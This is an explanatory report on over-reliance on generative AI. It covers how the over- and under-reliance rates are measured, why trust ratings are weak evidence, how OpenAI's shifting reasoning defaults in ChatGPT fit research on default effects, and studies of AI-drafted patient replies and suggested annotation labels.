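# Product defaults and over-reliance on generative AI

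## What is over-reliance, and how is it measured?

Over-reliance on generative AI means accepting AI output that is wrong. The idea predates chatbots. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1997 typology of automation use that distinguished misuse (relying on a machine too much) from disuse (relying on it too little). Chatbots and writing assistants come with defaults, which are choices already made for the user, such as whether the model searches the web, how sure it sounds, and whether the interface prompts the user to check its output. Different defaults may lead people to accept more or fewer wrong answers.

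In September 2026 New Mexico's Supreme Court fined a defence lawyer, Stephen Aarons, $5,000 and held him in contempt over a brief in a client's murder appeal. Aarons had given ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, presuming that it would generate "a bulletproof summary" (*New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, Reuters in The Jerusalem Post, 2026). The brief contained testimony from witnesses who do not exist. *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the court's order names four of them and records Aarons's admission that he verified neither the facts nor the legal authorities before signing.

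Aarons trusted the summary, in that he believed it would be sound. Trust is a user's attitude that a system will give good answers, and it is usually measured by ratings. He also relied on the summary when he filed it. Reliance is what a user does with an answer, such as accepting it, acting on it or sending it on. Because the answer was wrong, this was over-reliance. Under-reliance is rejecting output that is right, and appropriate reliance is accepting right output and rejecting wrong output. These definitions do not depend on how careful the user is. If ChatGPT had summarised the trial correctly, Aarons could have filed the brief just as blindly and his reliance would have counted as appropriate.

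### Four cells and two error rates

*Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft research synthesis by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, uses a four-cell table to classify answers by whether they are right or wrong and whether the user accepts or rejects them. The letters here stand for the number of answers in each cell.

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | Appropriate reliance (A) | Under-reliance (B) |
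| Answer is wrong | Over-reliance (C) | Appropriate reliance (D) |

The over-reliance rate is C / (C + D), the share of wrong answers that the user accepts. The under-reliance rate is B / (A + B), the share of right answers that the user rejects. Neither formula includes the model's error rate, so users could have an over-reliance rate of 80% even with a model that gives only one wrong answer in a thousand.

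*Thinking – Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports an experiment in which 359 people attempted seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Of these participants, 238 could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, at random. When participants consulted it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, so the under-reliance rate was 7.3% and the over-reliance rate was 79.8%. They were only slightly able to tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those who had it solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. This was a harsh test, because the puzzles were designed to mislead and the chatbot was wrong half the time, so 79.8% is not an estimate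 of the over-reliance rate in everyday use.

A user who rejects every answer has an over-reliance rate of zero, so a low rate can hide poor overall accuracy. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. Under the product's original default, a user accepts 76 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones. Under a more cautious default, the user accepts 64 right answers and 10 wrong ones. If the user answers the remaining questions alone and gets half of them right in both cases, the more cautious default reduces over-reliance but also lowers the expected number of correct answers from 80.5 to 77.

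| | Original default | Cautious default |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 80 | 76 | 64 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Answers rejected | 9 | 26 |
| Rejected, then answered correctly alone | 4.5 | 13 |
| Over-reliance rate | 75% | 50% |
| Under-reliance rate | 5% | 20% |
| Final accuracy | 80.5% | 77% |

Under the cautious default, the user rejects five more wrong answers and twelve more right ones. The user alone is right half the time, so on average rejecting those wrong answers gains 2.5 correct answers, and rejecting those right ones loses 6. A company that reported only over-reliance could announce a one-third reduction even though its users were getting more questions wrong.

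Whether the cautious default is better also depends on what the user can do without the model. If the user gets a share *h* of the rejected questions right, the cautious default gains 5*h* percentage points of accuracy and loses 12(1 − *h*), so it breaks even when *h* is 12/17, or about 71%. If the user can look up every rejected answer, *h* is 1 and the cautious default raises accuracy from 85% to 90%. Aarons was probably closer to this position than to the guesser's, since he had the trial transcript and could have searched it for the witnesses' names.

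Over-reliance can fall without under-reliance rising. In a later experiment with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid one group for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. That group rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, against 20.0% in the comparison group, and followed slightly more of the right ones (92.2% against 87.6%). Both rates are needed to distinguish this result from general suspicion of the chatbot, but studies do not consistently report both errors. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, all chosen because they measured appropriate reliance by behaviour. Thirteen reported over-reliance and eight reported under-reliance, though some of the others used related measures.

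### Where the table strains

Studies of over-reliance often count different things. In most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants answer alone, see the AI's advice and then answer again. Ten of the studies score only the cases in which the first answer and the advice conflict, so over-reliance means giving up a right answer for a wrong one. A person who starts out wrong, sees wrong advice and stays wrong counts as over-reliant in the four-cell table but is not counted under this stricter method. The stricter method avoids counting agreement as influence, but it requires a first answer, and few people write one down before they ask a chatbot.

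The choice of denominator can greatly change a figure. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI systems answering questions together, reports over-reliance of 1.7% and under-reliance of 3.9%. The 1.7% is a share of the cases where the humans were initially right, while the 79.8% from the puzzle experiment is a share of the wrong answers that people asked for and received. A reader can therefore learn almost nothing about which group was more careful by comparing the two.

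Over-reliance is harder to measure when the AI generates text. Passi and colleagues note that most research assumes a known right answer and output that is either wholly right or wholly wrong, but a brief with nine sound pages and one invented witness is neither. According to *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026), student writing also has no discrete recommendation to accept or reject. Researchers can instead measure how much of the AI's text ends up in the user's. Welzel and Vincent did this in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) with 47 people who wrote about a short story, and found that those who saw a fully formed AI answer wrote text closer to it. Because Welzel and Vincent had checked the suggestions for accuracy beforehand, their measure shows the AI's influence but not whether anyone accepted a mistake.

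Another objection is that counting outcomes is unfair to sensible users. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) argues that outcome counts cannot separate rational reliance from blind compliance. Passi and colleagues describe an alternative that grades the user's strategy. Under this approach, a person who is right 60% of the time and defers to a system that is right 99.999% of the time has acted appropriately, even when the system is wrong. That seems correct for judging the person, but the outcome count still matters for judging a product, because the errors users accept cause the damage. Most experiments use the outcome count.

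### Calibration

To do better than accepting everything, a user has to know which answers to doubt. Calibration is how closely stated or felt confidence matches how often answers are right. A model that gives 70% confidence for each of a hundred answers is well calibrated if about seventy are right. People's calibration can be measured the same way. In Shaw and Nave's first puzzle experiment, participants with the chatbot were 77.0% confident in their answers on average, against 65.3% for those without it. Accuracy was about 51% with the chatbot, averaged over the puzzles with right and wrong advice, and 45.8% without it. Confidence therefore exceeded accuracy by about 26 points with the chatbot and about 20 points without it.

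Good calibration does not guarantee that a user can pick out the errors. The model in the invented example could label all hundred of its answers "80% sure" and be perfectly calibrated, but the user could not tell which twenty to reject. A useful uncertainty signal (anything that indicates how likely an answer is to be wrong) has to show more doubt about the wrong answers than about the right ones.

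### Why a trust rating is weak evidence

Users' ratings of an assistant are easy to collect, but they don't always match how users act on its answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, measured both. In their first experiment, 123 students discussed five questions with an assistant built on GPT-4.5 and instructed to argue for an assigned answer. The students learned the correct answer after each conversation. For one group, the assistant argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations. These students still adopted its answer 61% of the time in the fifth, yet at the end they rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7.

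Over-reliance does not explain all of that gap. For the fifth question, the researchers picked one on which each student felt unsure, and they estimated the rate of switching by chance at about 40%. The assistant was also right for roughly half the students in that last conversation, so only part of the 61% reliance rate was over-reliance. Even so, anyone who had seen only the survey would have expected these students to ignore the assistant. Jones and colleagues found that when students received no feedback, they were not more likely to follow an accurate assistant. The consistently wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the consistently right one 38%.

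In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) found a moderate correlation of 0.425 between trust and following the AI's recommendation. Trust accounted for about 18% (0.425 squared) of the variation in how often people followed it. Within each explanation condition, however, more trusting people agreed with the AI less, although in one condition the relation was too weak to distinguish from none. The pooled correlation may therefore partly reflect differences between the conditions.

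People's trust in a system doesn't always match how much they rely on it. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, and someone in a hurry may pass on an answer they only half believe. A distrustful user may check an answer, find it sound and accept it. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which features of the task changed reliance without changing reported trust, and other work in which prompting people to deliberate reduced over-reliance but led to worse ratings. A company that chose its defaults by user ratings could therefore reject the ones that reduce over-reliance.

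Trust is still relevant. In Shaw and Nave's work, participants with higher trust in AI were more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers, and the odds rose about 3.5-fold with each standard deviation of trust. It may also matter when trust is measured. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that earlier studies found no link between people's general tendency to trust and their reliance, and instead measures trust after each decision.

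### Defaults and their three layers

A default is what a product does when the user has chosen nothing. Designers can set one in the interface, in the system's configuration or by training the model.

Interface settings determine what appears on the screen and which features start switched on. *Imposing AI* (2025) gives the example of Notion, a note-taking application, where a new database comes with an AI summary field that the user has to delete. Strava, an exercise tracker, introduced AI comments on workouts with no option to turn them off. System configuration covers which model answers, whether it searches the web and how long it works before replying. Many products offer a reasoning mode, in which the model takes longer and is usually more accurate, and this mode can be on or off by default. Trained behaviour includes hedging, tone and length. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that current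 models often "default to confident, fluent outputs", a tendency that comes from training rather than a menu setting.

The layers differ in how much the user can change. Users may be able to switch an interface setting on or off, or choose a model from a menu. With trained behaviour, they can usually only ask for something different in the prompt, which may not work. In a case like Aarons's, the interface could show the transcript page beside every quoted line, the configuration could give the model time to check its draft against the transcript, and training could teach the model to flag any witness it cannot find in the transcript.

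After a 60-year-old man who had sought diet advice from ChatGPT developed bromide poisoning, OpenAI referred a reporter to its legal terms, under which users should not treat the output as a sole source of truth, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*. Those terms assign responsibility, but they don't change ChatGPT's answers or what users see on the screen.

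### Testing a feature and testing a default

Experiments on over-reliance typically show a feature to one group, withhold it from another and compare the two. This estimates the feature's effect on people who see it. Making the feature the default only changes where users start, and they may then ignore it or switch it off. For example, if a warning cuts the over-reliance rate from 75% to 50% among people who see it, but 40% of users disable it, the rate across all users falls only to 60%, assuming those who disable it are otherwise like the rest.

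People who choose to consult a chatbot may well differ from those who don't. In the puzzle experiments the chatbot was optional, and participants opened it on about half of the puzzles. Those who trusted AI more opened it more often. The 79.8% therefore describes people who sought an answer. A product that displayed one unasked would also reach people who preferred to think for themselves, and the experiment cannot show whether they would resist it better or stop thinking. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, faced the same problem because some workers who received an AI tool did not use it. The study estimates the effect of having access to the tool separately from the effect of using it.

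The effect across everyone who receives a setting is more relevant to a decision about defaults. A direct test would randomly assign users to different starting settings and let them change those settings. It would then compare both error rates across everyone in each group, including people who switched the feature off on the first day.

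## Do people change the settings they are given?

People often keep the settings they are given. They are more likely to end up with an option if it is pre-selected, which researchers call the default effect. A default, whether careful or careless, would therefore affect many users who never open a settings menu. Researchers have proposed three reasons why people leave settings alone, and each suggests a different way to get them to switch.

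### Why defaults stick

The simplest reason people keep default settings is that changing them takes effort. To use a chatbot's reasoning mode, a user has to know that it exists, guess that it would help with their question, find the control and wait longer for the answer. If effort were the only reason, moving the control from a settings page to a button beside the text box should lead many more people to use it.

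People may also take a default as a recommendation, which researchers call endorsement. Someone who can't tell which mode is better may reasonably suppose that the company chose the one that suits most people. Sometimes the company tells them so. When OpenAI let ChatGPT users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" in August 2025, it wrote in its *ChatGPT release notes* that "Most users will want Auto". The advice may have been sound, but OpenAI also pays for the computing behind each answer, so its interests and the user's can differ. A more convenient button would do little for people who keep the default for this reason, because they would still need to be told when to use it.

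People also compare the alternatives with the default. In what researchers call endowment, people treat the current state as something they already have, and they tend to mind losing part of it more than they would enjoy an equal gain. A user who starts with reasoning on would see switching it off as a loss of accuracy, while a user who starts with fast answers would see switching reasoning on as a loss of speed. Both may keep the setting they started with, even though their options are identical. Users who start with fast answers have a further reason to stay, because they would notice the longer wait but not the errors that reasoning prevented.

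### How large is the default effect?

One meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) combined 58 studies of defaults with 73,675 participants. The average effect was d = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), where d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. For a yes-or-no choice, this corresponds to an odds ratio of about 3.4 (the logarithm of the odds ratio is approximately d × π/√3). If half of people would pick an option when it is not the default, about 77% would pick it when it is (odds of 3.4 to 1).

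Most of the studies found a positive effect, but several found no significant effect and two found that people moved away from the default. Effects were larger for consumer choices, smaller for environmental ones, and larger when the default worked through endorsement or endowment. The analysis did not find that effort explained the variation, so making a poor default easier to change may not help much. However, the studies differed in many ways at once, so comparing them gives weaker evidence about causes than a single experiment that varied the effort. All 58 studies also predate ChatGPT.

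Published averages may also be too high because of publication bias, in which journals prefer positive results and studies that found no effect go unpublished. In 2022 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a wider meta-analysis of more than 200 studies of nudges, which reported moderate publication bias. Nudges are changes to the way a choice is presented that leave every option available, such as defaults, reminders and simpler information. The average effect was d = 0.45, which the researchers later corrected to 0.43. They found that rearranging the options, which includes setting defaults, worked better than giving people information or reminding them of their intentions.

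Critics replied in the same journal within months. One group reanalysed the data by averaging over many statistical models of how unwelcome results might go unreported. Its estimate fell to d = 0.04, with an interval that included zero. On the scale used above, the original 0.45 would raise a 50% share to about 69%, and 0.04 would raise it to about 52%. Another group argued that a single average means little when the effects differ so much between settings.

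The reanalysis neither supported nor ruled out an average effect for the group of nudges that includes defaults. Corrections for missing studies are also unreliable when true effects vary this much, because small studies may report larger effects for legitimate reasons, such as testing a stronger intervention on a well-chosen group. Defaults probably do often change choices, but by less on average than 0.68. Neither meta-analysis is enough to predict the effect of one setting in one chatbot.

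### How OpenAI changed ChatGPT's reasoning default

OpenAI has changed ChatGPT's default for reasoning several times. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users by September 2025. Individuals can use it for free or pay for Go (the cheapest plan), Plus ($20 a month) or Pro (which costs more). The table shows whether ChatGPT automatically switched to a reasoning mode for harder questions.

| Starting date | Free and Go | Plus and Pro |
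|---|---|---|
| Before 7 August 2025 | No | No |
| 7 August 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| 11 December 2025 | No | Yes |
| 14 September 2026 | No | No |

Until August 2025, people who wanted a reasoning model had to pick one. The default was usually GPT-4o, which answered quickly, and paying users could choose slower reasoning models such as o3 from a menu. GPT-5 replaced both. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes a router, software that sends each message to either a fast model or a reasoning model based on the type of conversation, the difficulty of the question, the tools needed and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on signals including how often answers were correct, which answers people preferred and when they switched models by hand. Paying users could still select the reasoning model themselves.

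On 10 August, three days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman posted that the share of free users who used a reasoning model each day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus users from 7% to 24%. Çelebi (2025) reproduces the dated post in *OpenAI now gives all GPT-5 users more reasoning power*. Some later accounts get the timing wrong. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), for example, describes the rise among free users as happening over four months.

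The programmer Willison (2025) took the figures from before GPT-5 as showing how few people had used the old menu to move up from GPT-4o. Fast Company's *You're using ChatGPT all wrong* (2025) similarly concluded that many people were not getting the most out of AI. Even among people who paid for ChatGPT, 93% did not use a reasoning model on a given day. Some of them surely had no need for one. But within days, GPT-5's router was using reasoning for many more people, which suggests that lack of need was not the only reason so few had used it before.

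By the time of the "after" figures, OpenAI had made automatic selection the default, but it had not turned reasoning on for every question. The 76% of Plus users who did not use reasoning on a given day had therefore not necessarily refused it, since the router may have classified their questions as easy. Altman's figures also combine users the router sent to a reasoning model with users who chose one, so they don't show how much of the rise came from the router.

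### Why the August figures are not a clean experiment

The rise is consistent with the default effect, but OpenAI changed several other things in the same few days. The reasoning model was new and heavily publicised, so some paying users may have selected it out of curiosity. OpenAI also changed usage limits. According to Fast Company, Altman gave his figures as part of his response to Plus subscribers who were angry that OpenAI had drastically cut their limits. On the day he posted them, he also announced that OpenAI was "significantly increasing" the reasoning limits for Plus, and by 12 August those subscribers could send 3,000 messages a week to the reasoning model. People may use more reasoning when their limits are higher, whatever the default is.

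The 7% may also understate the change. OpenAI warned at launch that full reasoning might take a few days to reach all free users, so the figure may include people who did not yet have the feature. Nobody outside the company can tell the net effect of these influences. OpenAI could have kept a random group of users on the old menu for a month and compared them with everyone else, but it has not published such a comparison. The figures also cover only the first three days, so they don't measure what people did once the novelty had worn off.

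The measure counts people who used a reasoning model at least once on a given day, so someone who sent fifty messages and had one routed to reasoning counts the same as someone who used reasoning for all fifty. The number of users could therefore rise much more than the share of answers that involved reasoning.

The main limitation of Altman's figures is that they measure use of the reasoning mode, not reliance. If reasoning halved the number of wrong answers and users accepted the same share of those that remained, they would accept half as many errors, but their over-reliance rate would not change. The rate might rise if people took the longer wait as a sign of care and checked less.

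### The reversal

On 17 September 2025, OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users who selected the reasoning model a choice of thinking times. The new default, "Standard", was shorter than the previous default for Plus users, which became an option called "Extended". OpenAI said it made the change because some users found the answers too slow. ChatGPT remembered a user's choice, so users had to switch back only once, but they first had to notice that the default had changed.

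The larger reversal came on 11 December, when OpenAI removed automatic switching for Free and Go users, who would now get the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they selected "Thinking" from a menu. OpenAI wrote that this was "to maximize choice". The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* relays a different explanation from WIRED. A source familiar with the matter said the router had reduced the number of daily active users, because reasoning models could take minutes to answer a hard question. OpenAI told WIRED that feedback showed Free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience, and that it might bring the router back for free users once the technology improved.

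Cost may also have mattered, since reasoning models are more expensive to run. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* argues that OpenAI was almost certainly counting on many free users not checking which model they had. That is a guess about motive, though the old menu gives some reason to expect that few people would check. The explanations are compatible, and no published figures show how much each one mattered.

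If the report about daily use is right, some people apparently responded to the slower default by using ChatGPT less, rather than by keeping it or changing it. They did so even though OpenAI had added an "Answer now" button that cut the reasoning short, as The Decoder notes. A company that measured only the remaining users could wrongly conclude that people had accepted the slower default, because those who disliked it most had left.

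The December change could have been more informative than the August one. If the default had caused most of the rise in August, the use of reasoning among free users should have fallen back towards 1% once they had to select it again. If people had learned to value reasoning in the meantime, more of them should have kept choosing it. OpenAI's release notes don't include figures that would show which happened. The comparison would have been imperfect anyway, because a month before the change OpenAI had given its Instant model light reasoning for harder questions, so free users who didn't select reasoning may still have received some.

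Plus and Pro users kept automatic switching for the time being, but OpenAI changed the setting they had started with. It reduced the thinking time behind "Standard" on 10 January 2026, after observing that users preferred faster responses, and again slightly on 3 February. People who had left the setting alone got less reasoning under the same label. OpenAI also reduced "Extended" by mistake in January and restored it on 4 February, so for 25 days people who had deliberately chosen it got less reasoning than they had asked for. OpenAI attributes its adjustments to continuing experiments on the balance between quality and speed, but the notes don't include the results.

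### From automatic switching to a button and a slider

During 2026 OpenAI made the controls for reasoning easier to reach, while moving automatic switching out of the main menu. On 17 March it simplified the menu for paying users to "Instant", "Thinking" and "Pro", and put automatic switching behind a "Configure" option. Automatic switching stayed on for people whose last chat had used it. In April OpenAI moved the menu into the message box on the web version. In June it changed the labels again, to levels such as "Instant", "Medium" and "High", and moved automatic switching to the general settings.

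On 6 August OpenAI announced a slider that lets Plus and Pro users set how much thought goes into an answer, and a "Think" button for free users. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) presents the button as a way to give the free model more time on harder questions. By 14 August the button was available to Free and Go users on the web. A visible button makes reasoning mode easier to find, and its name suggests when to use it. But users still have to recognise a hard question, which is difficult if they don't know the subject.

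The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and restricts free users* doubts that more controls will help, since users had largely ignored the earlier menu. It also notes that "Think" makes the free tier's small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, work longer rather than switching to a stronger one. OpenAI objected to the suggestion that free users were getting a weaker experience, because Luna was better than the model it replaced. A better default model helps everyone who never changes a setting, including people who would have missed the button, even if the gap between the free and paid tiers grows.

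On 14 September 2026, OpenAI retired automatic switching from Instant to reasoning for Plus and Pro users as well. It removed the setting, by then called "Higher intelligence", from the web version on those plans, so people who liked automatic switching could no longer keep it there. OpenAI gave no reason for the change in the notes. ChatGPT can still switch by itself for safety reasons. On 7 October OpenAI introduced GPT-6, which can start to answer while it is still thinking and add further findings afterwards. This shortens the wait for an answer to begin, and could make it easier to leave reasoning on.

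OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list no later change to automatic reasoning in ordinary chats in the entries up to 30 November 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, Plus and Pro users now choose a thinking level, and Free and Go users press "Think". Business customers still have a setting that lets ChatGPT add reasoning automatically while "Instant" is selected. Most individual users therefore have to ask for reasoning themselves, as they did before GPT-5, though the controls are easier to find. OpenAI has not published how many do.

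### When people do change a setting

Low use of an option is a poor guide to whether people want it. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire o3 and GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT, describing them as older models with limited usage. By then only paying users could reach them, and only through the model settings. Some of that low usage must be because newer models were better, but some may be because of where OpenAI had put the old ones. A company that treats usage as a measure of preference can remove an option partly because its own default hid it.

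People can be quick to change a setting that keeps interrupting them. ChatGPT's Health feature lets users connect medical records and fitness data. In September 2026 OpenAI changed the permissions for new connections so that, by default, ChatGPT could use these data when relevant without asking each time. It justified this by reporting that more than 70% of Health users had already chosen to allow it. In its notes on the change, OpenAI doesn't explain how it had offered that choice, and answering a question on the screen takes less initiative than searching a menu. Still, repeated permission requests give people an obvious reason to look for the switch, while a fast but wrong answer doesn't. Users may therefore be more likely to turn off a default that prompts them to be careful than one that lets them be careless.

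## What happens when AI text appears without being asked for?

ChatGPT's reasoning settings affect answers to questions the user chose to ask, but other products show AI text to people who haven't asked for any. A search engine may place an AI summary above its links, a hospital's messaging system may offer the doctor a drafted reply, and document-sorting software may suggest a label for each document. The user then sees the AI's output before forming their own view. This can save work and improve the result, but it can also lead people to accept mistakes they wouldn't have made alone.

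Companies have also added AI features to programs that people already use. *Imposing AI* draws on 90 examples from 53 apps and programs, which three design researchers began collecting in September 2024. WhatsApp's search bar, which people had used to find contacts and conversations, now also led to Meta's AI assistant. Snapchat kept its assistant at the top of the chat list, and users could not remove it. On Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones, a long press on the power button opened Google's Gemini. The examples are not a representative sample, and the researchers didn't measure whether the designs changed anyone's decisions. In many of these cases, the user has to press a button or type something before AI text appears. Summaries and drafts don't require this step, so people who never meant to consult an AI may read them anyway.

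### How a suggestion becomes an anchor

Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. Someone who reads an AI draft first already has an answer, so thinking of alternatives seems like extra work. They edit the draft instead of judging the question afresh. An omission is harder to notice in a finished text than a wrong word, so they may never consider a diagnosis or an argument that the draft left out.

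In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy experts listed the topics in interviews about AI policy in India. Two of them received a list from GPT-4 and mostly grouped or removed its topics rather than adding their own. They agreed on 12 topics, while the two experts without the list agreed on 27. All four then settled on a final list of 20, and GPT-4 had missed five of these entirely, including policing and surveillance. With only two experts in each group, personal habits could explain part of the difference.

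Correcting a suggestion also takes effort, which may discourage people from rejecting it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Some had to type the right figure whenever they rejected one, while others only had to mark it as wrong. Those who had to type accepted more of the wrong figures but rejected fewer of the correct ones, so their overall accuracy was similar (68% against 66%). Participants caught 82% of the figures with mistakes such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that broke the rules on what to count. Showing people three wrong figures at the start did not make them more careful later, and a bonus for the most accurate tenth did not improve accuracy.

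For numerical judgements, researchers can measure how strongly a suggestion influences someone with the weight of advice, (F − I) / (A − I), where I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. If a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, the weight is 0.5. Moving halfway can be sensible, because averaging two independent estimates tends to cancel some of their errors.

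Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts make such estimates for 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their accuracy overall. Its estimate influenced their final answers almost as much as their own first estimates did, and its influence grew under time pressure. But in about 7% of cases, experts who had been right on their own gave a wrong estimate after seeing faulty advice. Some of these changes may not have been caused by the AI, since no one repeated the task without it.

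### Advice on request and advice by default

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested both advice that people could request and advice that appeared automatically. Participants answered six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always answer "I don't know". By design, the advice was usually wrong. The table shows how often participants answered "I don't know" in two of the experiments (843 and 853 participants). When money was at stake, participants gained money for right answers and lost it for wrong ones.

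| | No AI | With AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| Advice on request, money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| Automatic advice, no money at stake | 35% | 1% |
| Automatic advice, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

People almost stopped admitting ignorance in both experiments. When they could request advice and had no money at stake, they gave the right answer 11% of the time, compared with 28% for people without AI. When the advice appeared automatically, they were right 7% of the time. In an earlier experiment in the series, access to advice raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 but made people less accurate.

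Participants who had to request advice did so for 5.3 of the six questions on average, so showing it automatically could do little additional harm. It could do more where people seek advice less often, as they did in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments. Marcoccia and colleagues also ran the two versions as separate experiments, so the difference between 11% and 7% is not a randomised comparison of the two defaults. Because the advice was deliberately wrong, the results can't be used to estimate how much people would gain from seeing good advice they hadn't thought to request.

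### Drafted replies to patients

More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help clinicians with messages from patients. Biro and colleagues tested such drafts in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 practising primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies, four of which contained serious errors. One draft had a typo in a medicine's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

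PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that doctors missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty AI drafts on average, and only one doctor fixed all four. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited, while others changed the text but left the error in. Even so, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

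All of the doctors saw drafts, so the simulation can't show how many would have made the same mistakes, such as missing the blood clot, when writing from scratch. Serious errors may also be less common in practice than the four in 18 that Biro and colleagues planted. Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems* describes a 2024 study in which cancer doctors judged that 7.1% of GPT-4's drafts could put the patient at risk if left unedited, and that 58.3% were fit to send as they were. Fewer errors would mean less danger overall, but each one might be harder to catch, because a long run of good drafts gives doctors little reason to stay alert.

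In real clinics, staff ignore most AI-drafted replies to patients. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York for ten months and found that they used 19.4% of the drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, and most of the live trials among them also found low use, between 12% and 36%. In one of these trials, clinicians sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing.

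Low use doesn't mean clinicians are good at catching errors. They may ignore a draft because the message needs no reply, and the New York system wrote drafts even for the 80% of messages that never received a reply. Overall usage also doesn't show what clinicians do with faulty drafts. The options on the screen may matter too. Biro and colleagues gave doctors drafts to review and edit, whereas clinicians in New York could start from the draft, write from scratch or use their usual reply screen, according to NYU's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. Offering a draft beside an empty box may preserve more independent judgement than filling the box with it, but these two studies differ in too many other ways to settle the question.

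The drafts save clinicians little time. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that the New York clinicians saved about 20 seconds when they used a draft, though reading drafts they didn't use could offset that. In one trial that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians reported a lighter workload even though they spent as long reading and writing as before. In another, clinicians took longer to read messages and no less time to reply, and their replies were longer. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which describes an analysis of 146,000 patient conversations, reports that errors in the drafts can slow doctors down.

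Drafts can still lead to better replies. Hu and colleagues describe a study in which retina specialists answered patients' questions alone or with GPT-4's help. Other specialists rated the assisted answers highest for quality, and the specialists who wrote them reported saving time. A clinic that turned drafts off to prevent over-reliance would also lose these benefits.

### Suggested labels

Annotators, who sort text into categories, often start from a model's suggestions, and the effect of this default on their choices is easy to measure. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators, most of whom tagged quotes from conversations about COVID-19 vaccination in New York. Five people tagged each quote, and some groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4. A majority of the five chose 40% of GPT-4's labels when they saw no suggestions,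 and 81% to 87% when they did, depending on how the suggestions appeared. When the screen highlighted GPT-4's labels in advance, all five annotators chose 38% of them, compared with 8% without suggestions.

The suggestions changed what a reader would conclude from the conversations. Annotators working alone found four quotes out of 200 in which people based their vaccine decisions on data, while those who saw the suggestions found 19. The task was subjective, so the larger number isn't necessarily wrong. But a company that used such labels to test its own model would get an inflated score. GPT-4's average score for agreement with the human labels rose from 0.47 to 0.79 (1 is perfect) when the annotators had seen its suggestions.

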